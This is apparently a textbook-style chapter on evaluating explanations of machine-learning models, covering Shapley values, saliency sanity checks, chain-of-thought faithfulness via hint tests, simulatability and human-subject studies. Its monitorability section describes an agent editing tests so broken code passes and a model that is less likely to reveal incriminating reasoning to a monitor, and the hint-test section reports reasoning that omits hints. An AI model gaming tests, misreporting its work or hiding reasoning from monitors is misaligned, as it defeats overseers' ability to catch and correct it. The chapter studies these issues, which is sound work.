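Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, examined a similar dispute about Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature becomes known, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time. At each step, the calculation needs values for the features still unknown. The interventional version fills them in without regard to the known features, so it may combine a height of 1.50 metres with a weight of 120 kilograms. The observational version uses values that usually occur with the known ones.

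The choice between the interventional and observational versions can determine whether a feature is given any importance. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The interventional version gave body mass index no importance because the model never received it as an input. The observational version gave it some importance because body mass index correlates with features the model uses.

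Chen and colleagues then compared the two versions on two tasks. In the first, they replaced up to ten of each loan applicant's features with the average value, starting with those ranked most important. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This is unsurprising, because in a linear model the interventional score equals the change in output from setting a feature to its average. In the second task, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking found more of the 40, because the model used only some of the correlated genes and the observational version shared credit among them. They concluded that the right version depends on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial.

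Being "true to the data" in Chen and colleagues' sense does not guarantee the SAP, however. Wilming and colleagues calculated that the observational version also gives importance to x₂, because x₂ is informative once x₁ is known. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate several meanings of "irrelevant" and argue that no single one is correct. Their definitions give different answers for x₂:

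| Sense of relevance | Question | Is x₂ relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Does the output change if only this number changes? | Yes |
| Marginal | Is the feature associated with the class on its own? | No |
| Conditional | Does it add information when the other features are known? | Yes |
| Risk | Are the best possible predictions worse without it? | Yes |
| Causal | Would changing it in the world change the class? | No |

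The SAP uses the marginal sense, which can be too strict. In the *XAI-TRIS* task with both shapes, each pixel of a shape is bright in half the images of either class, so no single pixel is associated with the class. A method that marked the shapes would violate the SAP, read literally, even though they alone determine the class. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also accepting features that are linked to the class by construction.

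The functional sense has its own difficulty, because whether a model "uses" a feature can depend on how that feature changes. Haufe and colleagues show this with an even simpler example, in which x₁ = y − x₂ and the model recovers y by adding the two features. If y is 5 and x₂ is 2, then x₁ is 3 and the output is 5. If someone changes only x₂ to 4 in the data file, the output becomes 7. But if the quantity that x₂ measures really rises to 4, x₁ falls to 1 and the output stays at 5.

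Another problem with benchmarks that have a fixed right answer is that the trained model may not use the features the tester expected. Examples are a detector that needs only one of two affected lungs and the model that recognises the shadow from one square. Relevance mass accuracy partly solves this problem because it doesn't penalise a map for leaving out informative features, but it does penalise a faithful map that marks suppressors. *XAI-Units* (2025) instead builds models whose behaviour is known, so that the right answer comes from the model itself. However, these models may have little in common with a network trained on real X-rays.

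The purpose of an explanation settles part of the dispute. An applicant who wants a bank's model to approve a loan needs to know what changes the model's output. So does a developer who wants to delete unused inputs, because deleting x₂ would raise the error rate from about 3% to 13%. For both, an attribution should be true to the model.

A biologist looking for genes linked to a disease has no use for suppressors and needs the SAP. A doctor deciding what to treat needs more than the SAP, because treating a symptom may leave the disease unchanged. A bank customer who wants to become less likely to default, not just get a better score, also needs more than the SAP.

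Chen and colleagues think that explanations that are true to the model are best for most uses, while Haufe and colleagues argue that even checking a model requires the SAP. A radiologist may reject a sound detector because its heat map marks a region unrelated to pneumonia. In a hiring model, a weight on the applicant's sex may mean that the model uses sex to predict performance, or that it removes the influence of sex from another feature. An explanation that is true to the model cannot distinguish these cases. Pattern would give sex a score of zero in the second case, but auditors need both kinds of information because they may also need to know that sex enters the calculation at all.

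### Randomising the model

Some checks don't need a known right answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) describes one that replaces a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random numbers. Everything the model has learned is in its weights, so if a heat map stays the same after the replacement, it cannot be explaining what the model learned.

The tester makes a heat map, randomises the weights and makes a new map for the same image. One version of the test randomises the layers cumulatively until the whole network is random, and another randomises one layer at a time. A related test compares the model with one trained on shuffled labels. In both tests, the tester measures how similar the maps are, for example with a rank correlation, and low similarity counts as a pass.

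According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested passed fully. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes guided backpropagation, a gradient-based method that produces sharp, convincing pictures, as one of the methods that are independent of the model's weights.

The test is not very repeatable. Some similarity measures registered a difference between maps that looked almost the same. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result also depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object on an empty background, a map may mark that object whether the weights are trained or random. Guided backpropagation passed the test when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label.

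Passing the randomisation test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. In the two-feature example, the gradient equals the weights and would pass, even though it gives x₂ the larger score. A faulty program that swapped the scores of x₁ and x₂ would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore claims too much when it treats low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the marked regions "are indeed what the model sees".

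A more demanding check compares properly trained models that have learned different things. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on photographs of cats and dogs. For one group of models, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it was a useful clue. For a second group, they put the watermark on half of each class, and they trained a third group without it.

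The first group relied on the watermark. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their scores fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. Scores for the models trained without the watermark fell only from 0.90 to 0.87 when it appeared on half the test images.

The heat maps hardly reflected this. All five methods tested gave pixels under a watermark about twice the average importance, however the model had been trained. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure. Whether watermarks had been a useful clue or an uninformative mark in training explained 2% to 3%. Models trained without watermarks had the highest values.

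These maps were not true to the data or, as far as the performance figures can show, to the model, which is a problem for both sides of the dispute. When the researchers stored the same pictures with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones, two of the methods gave the watermarked area less importance than usual, so these methods probably respond to the size of the stored numbers. The study used convolutional networks and everyday photographs, so other networks or medical images could give different results.

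### Small changes to the input

Another common check is whether the explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly. If a little noise leaves an X-ray and the detector's answer practically unchanged, a completely different heat map would be hard to trust. A usual measure is max-sensitivity:

Max-sensitivity = largest ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ for any x′ within a distance r of x

Φ(x) is the list of scores for the input x, and the double bars stand for the distance between two lists. A lower max-sensitivity is better. In practice, testers try several random changes and take the largest difference they find. The result depends on r and on the scale of the scores, since halving every score also halves the result.

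A perfect max-sensitivity of zero is easy to get. A heat map that is the same for every patient achieves it, as does the gradient of any linear model, including the one that relies on x₂. But a correct explanation may have to be unstable. If a slight change to an X-ray makes the detector switch from evidence in the left lung to evidence in the right, a faithful map has to shift too. Max-sensitivity alone doesn't show whether the instability comes from the explanation method or the model.

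Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, require a single method to give consistent explanations for related cases and different methods to agree with each other. They argue that agreement between methods is not enough on its own, because all the methods may give the same wrong explanation. But an explanation can meet both requirements and still mislead. In the two-feature example, the scores from gradients, pixel flipping, permutation importance and SHAP change little or not at all when the input changes slightly, and all four methods give x₂ a non-zero score. A biologist who took this as evidence that x₂ is linked to the disease would be mistaken.

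## Testing whether a language model's stated reasoning explains its answer

The explanations discussed so far are mostly scores that a tester computes from outside the model. A language model can also explain itself in ordinary sentences. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and most will give reasons afterwards if a user asks.

A language model's stated reasoning can sound right without describing what produced the answer. The model writes its reasoning one token at a time, as it writes any other text. Training rewards text that people rate highly or that ends in a correct answer, but it does not normally compare the text with the calculations inside the model.

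The written steps have some influence on the answer, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning of Claude models short or inserted mistakes into it, and the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks (described in Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). There is also evidence that a model's internal state partly determines the outcome before the writing starts. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input, to predict whether the model would use a planted hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes' predictions were as good as those of a second language model that had read all of the reasoning.

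### The hint test

The hint test plants a known influence and checks whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, for example the opinion of a Stanford professor.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in these cases mentions the hint.

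Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 questions, first without a hint and then with one. 200 answers move to the hinted option, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of them, a raw rate of 25%. But a model's answers can vary between runs, so some of the 200 would have moved anyway. To estimate how many, the tester asks all the questions again without a hint. If 40 answers move to the hinted option between the two runs without hints, the hint accounts for at least 160 of the 200 moves, or 80%. The corrected rate is 0.25 / 0.8, or about 31%.

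*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a correction of this kind and caps the result at 1. The correction favours the model because it assumes that all 50 mentions belong to the 160 cases, and 160 is the smallest number that fits the data.

The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. As Young reports, they added six types of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA, two standard multiple-choice benchmarks. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate of acknowledgement only modestly before it levelled off.

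Young repeated the test in early 2026 with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the switched answers, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference.

DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first study, and that his judge defined acknowledgement more broadly. One of his hints instructed the model to use the information. Young also did not correct for chance switches; doing so would have raised the rates further.

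Users who see only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### How the judge changes the result

Researchers still have to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) scored the same 10,276 switched answers with different classifiers. One searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and passed the remaining cases to three language models, which voted. The other was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the answer depended on the hint.

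| Source of the hint | Switched answers | Phrases, then vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An expert's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
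| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The classifiers disagree most on hints that give an expert's opinion. A model may write that a professor favours option C and then appear to work out the answer independently. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for dependence on the hint may not. The choice of classifier also affects rankings, with Qwen3.5-27B first under one and seventh under the other. The phrase search alone gave 74.4% overall, although Young's breakdown by type of hint implies about 82%. Young had no human labels to check the classifiers against, so the study can't show which is right.

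*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) questions what the test measures, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the hint might lead a model to examine option C first, and the model might then find good reasons for C that contribute to its answer. If it gave those reasons but left out the hint, its account would be incomplete but not false.

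The test also works only if models follow hints. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) expect its signal to vanish as models improve. They quote the model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic acknowledges that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The signal was still present in the open-weight models Young tested, which switched to the hinted option in 20% to 45% of cases.

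### Predicting the model's answers to related questions

Counterfactual simulatability is the extent to which an explanation of one answer helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. An observer would expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the observer about the model. Chen, Zhong and colleagues used two scores, both limited to questions for which the explanation implies an answer:

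Precision = share of these questions on which the observer's prediction matches the model's answer

Generality = 1 − average similarity between these questions

GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84% on yes-or-no questions. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found the explanations (correlations of about 0.01 to 0.02), so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make them more informative.

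Precision alone can flatter an explanation, because the observer might have predicted the answers just as well without it. Mayne and colleagues therefore measure the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer predicts 80 of 100 answers correctly without the explanation and 86 with it, the NSG is 0.06 / 0.20, or 0.3. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the explanations mislead the observer.

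Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Five language models acted as observers and predicted each model's answer for a similar case, which for most datasets differed in at most two features. Every model's explanations improved these predictions, with an NSG between 11% and 36.5%. The average NSG was lowest for moral dilemmas (6%) and highest for diabetes (42.8%).

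Around nine-tenths of this gain came from reasons that another model could supply. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the NSG fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Mayne and colleagues take this drop as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

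Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the four men to save the women.

Researchers can use the same comparison for other kinds of explanation and other observers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it to compare models' own reasons with feature attributions put into words, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes people as observers.

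### Monitorability

A chain of thought can be unfaithful and still help a supervisor monitor an AI agent. Suppose an agent has to repair a program and instead edits the tests so that the faulty program passes. If the chain of thought mentions the edit, the supervisor can catch it, even if the stated reason for it is false. Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor, often another language model, can detect a given property of the agent's behaviour by reading its reasoning.

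Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed three kinds of test in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), which *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) summarises:

- Intervention tests change the input and check whether the monitor finds evidence that the change influenced the behaviour. The hint test is a close relative.
- Process tests take correct answers and check whether the monitor can find a valid route to the solution in the reasoning.
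- Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor detects a property that testers have labelled independently from the model's actions or output, such as cheating on programming tasks that are impossible to solve honestly.

Guan and colleagues also compare monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything. For example, if a monitor caught 60% of the cheating from the actions alone and 85% with the reasoning added, the reasoning would have raised the detection rate by 25 percentage points.

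The result depends on both the monitor and the model, since a better monitor may find more in the same text. For intervention tests, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* uses the corrected rate from the hint test but counts the monitor's flags instead of mentions. A monitor that flagged every case would get the maximum score of 1, so the score means little without a false-alarm rate.

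The latest frontier result comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, which states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The overview gives no figure for the decrease. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the system card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths". OpenAI's concerns about evasion rest largely on tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection, so these tests do not show how often monitoring would fail in ordinary use.

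OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation with over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Lower monitorability makes this comparison harder to interpret, because fewer flags may mean less misbehaviour or more misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider it alongside the limitations of monitoring.

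### Benchmarks for explanations of a model's internals

Researchers can also study the model's internal numbers instead of its words. A sparse autoencoder takes the list of numbers that one layer of a model produces and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, corresponds to a concept people can understand, such as "text in French".

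Nobody knows which concepts a language model uses, so *SAEBench* (2025), the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, relies on indirect measures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of these measures and ran each one five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. The last column of the table shows the standard deviation as a percentage of the average score, across the settings he reports.

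| Metric | What it scores | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | Whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept, such as a text's language | 0.2% |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | The same | 0.3% to 1.2% |
| Autointerp | Whether a language model can predict from a latent's written label when the latent is active | 0.5% |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents alters a chosen attribute of one entity without affecting related ones | 0.2% to 2.8% |
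| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting latents removes a bias, such as a classifier's assumption that doctors are male | 3% to 6% |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting latents harms the classifier for one concept more than those for others | 3% to 39% |

The last two metrics have a more serious fault than noise. At some settings, their scores fell during training, which would make an untrained autoencoder look better than a trained one. On artificial data with known concepts, scores for spurious correlation removal were negatively correlated with true quality when the test deleted many latents. This is a problem because removing a bias is one of the more practical uses of an autoencoder.

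The better metrics are still often unreliable for comparing slight variations of one design, which is the comparison researchers usually make. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished four such variants from noise, and four of those seven measure only how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the original numbers.

Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) instead test two kinds of method in *MIB*, a benchmark with four tasks and five models. The first kind finds a circuit, meaning the components and connections that matter most for a task. The score is the area under a faithfulness curve as the circuit grows (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). This resembles the insertion score, with parts of the model in place of pixels. The second kind finds where a model represents a particular variable, such as the digit carried in an addition. The tester changes the variable there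 and checks whether the output changes as expected.

In this second part, sparse autoencoder latents did no better than the model's ordinary neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns from examples where the variable is known. Ranking autoencoders against each other therefore doesn't show whether any of them is worth using.

*MIB* and most *SAEBench* metrics start from a task or concept the tester has chosen. An auditor looking for an unknown fault has no such starting point, and none of these scores measures whether the explanation would help find the fault.

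## Testing explanations on people

Comprehensibility is how well people can understand and use an explanation. A faithful heat map doesn't help a radiologist who can't interpret it. Testers can measure comprehensibility directly only by giving people explanations and recording what they do.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they do:

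- Application-grounded evaluation: the intended users do their real task, or part of it. Radiologists diagnose patients with the help of the detector and its heat maps, and the tester counts their errors.
- Human-grounded evaluation: people, often without special training, do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Volunteers might look at X-rays with heat maps and guess the detector's answer.
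- Functionally grounded evaluation: nobody takes part. The tester computes a proxy, such as a deletion score or the number of features in the explanation.

Evaluations further down the list are cheaper but give less direct evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider computed proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. They also say that a claim should match the level of evaluation, so a researcher who has only computed numbers should not claim that doctors will understand the model better. For real tasks, they recommend comparing the machine's explanations with ones that people write. A heat map, for example, may help a radiologist slightly but be much less useful than a colleague's explanation.

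### What testers record

In forward simulation, participants see an input, often with an explanation, and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. This is the same idea as counterfactual simulatability for language models, with people making the predictions. The table lists the main measures.

| Measure | What the tester records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation accuracy | How often participants predict the model's output | The explanation may give the output away |
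| Decision accuracy | How often participants' own decisions are right, with and without the explanation | Can hide changes in when people follow the model |
| Time | How long a decision takes | A fast decision may be a careless one |
| Confidence | How sure participants say they are | Can rise for wrong decisions too |
| Rated clarity | Whether participants find the explanation clear | A clear explanation may be false |
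| Reliance on wrong advice | How many of the model's errors participants accept | Requires enough errors to count |

Reliance on wrong advice needs its own count. Suppose radiologists review the example detector's 1,000 test answers, 100 of which are wrong:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Radiologists' decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without heat maps | 810 | 40 | 870 |
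| With heat maps | 850 | 80 | 870 |

The radiologists' accuracy is 87% in both cases, but with heat maps they accept twice as many of the detector's errors.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on how explanations affect people's reliance on AI, which had mixed results. In some, explanations made people follow a model more whether or not it was right, while in others they reduced excessive reliance. When Spitzer and colleagues gave participants incorrect explanations in a task on architectural styles, the participants also did worse afterwards without the AI.

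### Predicting the model's answers

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six attribution methods with forward simulation. The study recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 in each of three tasks. Participants saw five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. They did this three times. Most groups also saw heat maps while learning, but nobody saw them while predicting. Otherwise, a heat map that encoded the answer, say with a dot on the left for "wolf", would let participants score perfectly without learning how the model works.

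The utility score is a group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of a group that learned without explanations, combined over the three rounds. The accuracies below are averages over the rounds.

| Task | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with the best method | Utility of the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf (the model uses the background) | 62% | 82% (Grad-CAM) | 1.06 to 1.34 |
| Leaves of two plant families | 75% | 85% (Saliency and SmoothGrad) | 1.05 to 1.13 |
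| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 60% (Saliency) | 0.90 to 1.00 |

Saliency, a simple gradient method, was among the least useful methods in the husky task but among the most useful in the leaf task. No method helped in the fox task. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which parts of an image affect the model's output, but not which properties of those parts matter. If the map marks the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model is using their size, shape or colour.

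Methods with better deletion scores were no more useful than the others, and some of the best-scoring ones were among the least useful. But the methods also differed in how their maps looked and how complicated they were, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of faithfulness.

To isolate the effect of correctness, Baer and colleagues controlled how correct the explanations were. Their 200 participants looked at jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on one short stretch of the curve, which contained a peak in class A and a valley in class B. Other parts of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the explanation, a heat map, to find the right stretch. They predicted the class of 20 curves with feedback and then of 20 more without it.

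Each participant saw heat maps of only one quality level. The highlighted area either covered the decisive stretch completely or was shifted to overlap it by 85%, 70% or 55%. The heat maps stayed visible during the test but could not reveal the answer, because the position of the stretch was unrelated to the class.

| Correctness | Participants | Average accuracy | Difference from 100%, in percentage points (95% interval) | Described the rule correctly |
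|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | – | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the interval includes both no loss and a loss of almost 15 points.

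Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, because accuracy hardly fell between 70% and 55%. However, the group at 70% was only about four points above chance, which left little room for a further drop. Accuracy fell by 6.6 and 8.1 points over the first two steps down, so a steady decline that stops at chance would fit the results about as well as a threshold.

The averages also combine two kinds of participant. Of the 51 people shown fully correct heat maps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, while many others stayed near chance. Nobody in the groups whose heat maps were 70% or 55% correct got more than 15 right. Worse heat maps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

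Even participants who predicted the AI well often couldn't say what it was doing. Of the 23 in the top group, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to match the shape under the highlight to a class without being able to put it into words, and a short written answer is only a rough measure of understanding. But if those who described a wrong rule believed it, forward simulation accuracy overstates their understanding. Such a user could predict a model well until the real rule and the imagined one gave different answers.

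### Making decisions with explanations

Most users have to make decisions, such as whether to block a payment or grant a loan, rather than predict what a model will do. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested explanations for such decisions at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, using data on card fraud, credit, home-equity loans, income and maternal health.

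For each case, participants saw the model's risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short written reasons. They chose "risk" or "no risk" and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The layout was always the same, but the Shapley values came from eight formulations that differ in how they fill in features treated as unknown.

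The table gives odds ratios. The odds of a right decision are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so 80% accuracy means odds of 4. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means no difference from reviews without an explanation. A clarity ratio of 1 means no difference from the average explanation.

| Filling for unknown features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
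|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Random values within a range (uniform) | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Values taken together from other cases (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Values taken separately from other cases (joint-marginal) | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values that usually occur with the known ones (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from altered cases with a different output (counterfactual) | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
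| Values from cases with outputs in a chosen range (filtered conditional) | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No formulation reliably improved accuracy or saved time, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect on accuracy. The standard error for the joint-marginal version implies a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.7 for the odds ratio. If participants made 80% of decisions correctly without an explanation, the true figure with one could be from about 76% to 87%, and either extreme would matter to a bank. To rule out a useful gain, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a gain would be useful and then collect enough reviews to exclude it.

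Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that explanations consistently increased confidence, though the increase was clear only for the average-value, conditional and counterfactual versions and almost absent for the uniform one. They see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine too readily. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason to check for this bias, but participants may have followed the model just as often as before and only felt more confident. The study does not report how often participants accepted wrong scores with and without explanations, which would be a direct test.

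The participants were also not typical users. Only five of the 37 were professional fraud analysts, and 25 already knew Shapley values. The screen resembled a real fraud tool, so the study was closer to actual work than a task about foxes, but it could not show how analysts adapt to a tool over months.

The simpler experiments resemble real work even less. Half of Baer and colleagues' participants finished within about 12 minutes, and 23 of the 200 described only the heat map when asked for the AI's rule, as if they had never related it to the curve. A radiologist would have weeks to get used to the format, but she might look at the hundredth heat map of the day less carefully than a paid volunteer looks at the tenth. An experiment can therefore underestimate or overestimate how useful an explanation is at work.

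### Sparsity and other stand-ins

Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, developers often use sparsity as a proxy for comprehensibility. A sparse explanation concentrates on a few features, and the assumption is that people find it easier to take in. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues calculate it as

Sparsity ratio = sum of the absolute scores / square root of the sum of the squared scores

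A lower ratio means a sparser explanation. It is 1 if a single feature has all the importance and 2 if four features share it equally. The heat map with scores of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for the four regions of an X-ray has a ratio of 0.8/0.469, or about 1.7.

The ratio does not account for differences between readers. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that people organise information into "cognitive chunks", which depend on their expertise. A doctor may treat "neurological disorder" as one item, while a layperson sees a list of unfamiliar diseases. It is also unclear how to compare five features with five typical examples, since each example contains much more information.

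The few results from people are inconsistent. Colin and colleagues measured how complicated a heat map was by how well it compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler maps were more useful in the husky task, but the leaf task gave no clear result. At Feedzai, sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. But every chart had four bars, no matter how sparse the full explanation was, so participants never compared a short explanation with a long one.

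None of the other metrics at Feedzai was positively associated with clarity or confidence either. The zero version had the best deletion score but the lowest clarity rating. The filtered conditional version was the sparsest and had the best insertion score, but its clarity rating was the second lowest.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, asked the same question about counterfactual explanations. For example, a model that classifies a mushroom as poisonous might classify it as edible if its odour were not fishy. 167 participants rated 12 such explanations each, from a pool of 85, on whether the model's answer seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged the five ratings into a combined score and compared the ratings with seven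 metrics:

- Sparsity: how many features the explanation changes.
- Proximity: how far the altered case is from the original.
- Closeness: how far the altered case is from real training cases.
- Diversity: how unrelated the changed features are to each other.
- Oracle score: whether a second model agrees with the new classification.
- Trust score: how much nearer the altered case is to its new class than to any other.
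- Completeness: how much of the importance of the model's top five features belongs to the features changed.

| Data | Explanations | Metrics that correlated with ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | Several, including sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity | −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity | 30 | Diversity, trust score and completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | 25 | None | Not significant |
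| All | 85 | Trust score | 0.31 (combined score) |

Across all 85 explanations, the other six metrics were almost uncorrelated with the combined score (between −0.1 and 0.1). Even the trust score accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the combined score.

The direction of these correlations is uncertain because 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no" on the questionnaire, and Liedeker and colleagues do not mention reversing the scale. They interpret the negative values for mushrooms as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. If they did not reverse the scale, low numbers meant good ratings, so participants preferred more and larger changes, and explanations with higher trust scores got worse ratings. Either way, diversity was correlated with ratings in opposite directions for mushrooms and obesity, so it cannot serve as a general proxy for perceived quality.

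The weak results are less conclusive. With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Participants also agreed little with each other, and even their average ratings were only modestly reliable. This limits the correlation that any metric can reach to roughly the square root of the ratings' reliability. If the reliability were 0.5, for example, a perfect metric would reach only about 0.7.

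Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from each of the 127 possible combinations of the metrics. Most attempts did worse than predicting the average rating every time, which is not surprising with so few explanations to learn from.

### Why ratings and performance diverge

People's ratings of their understanding and their performance often measure different things. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59% of participants who saw fully correct heat maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This fell to 40% when the heat maps were 70% correct and 37% when they were 55% correct, although both of these groups performed close to chance and had received feedback on 20 predictions. Correlations between ratings and accuracy were 0.28 to 0.43 with fully correct heat maps, but most were close to zero in the other groups.

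One likely reason is that people judge what they can see. The shifted heat maps had the same colours and smoothness as the correct ones, so people could not tell from their appearance that they were wrong. A person can also find a bar chart clear without learning whether the model's score is right in that case. At Feedzai, people rated the joint-marginal version clearest, but the conditional version raised their confidence most, so two ratings from the same people can favour different explanations.

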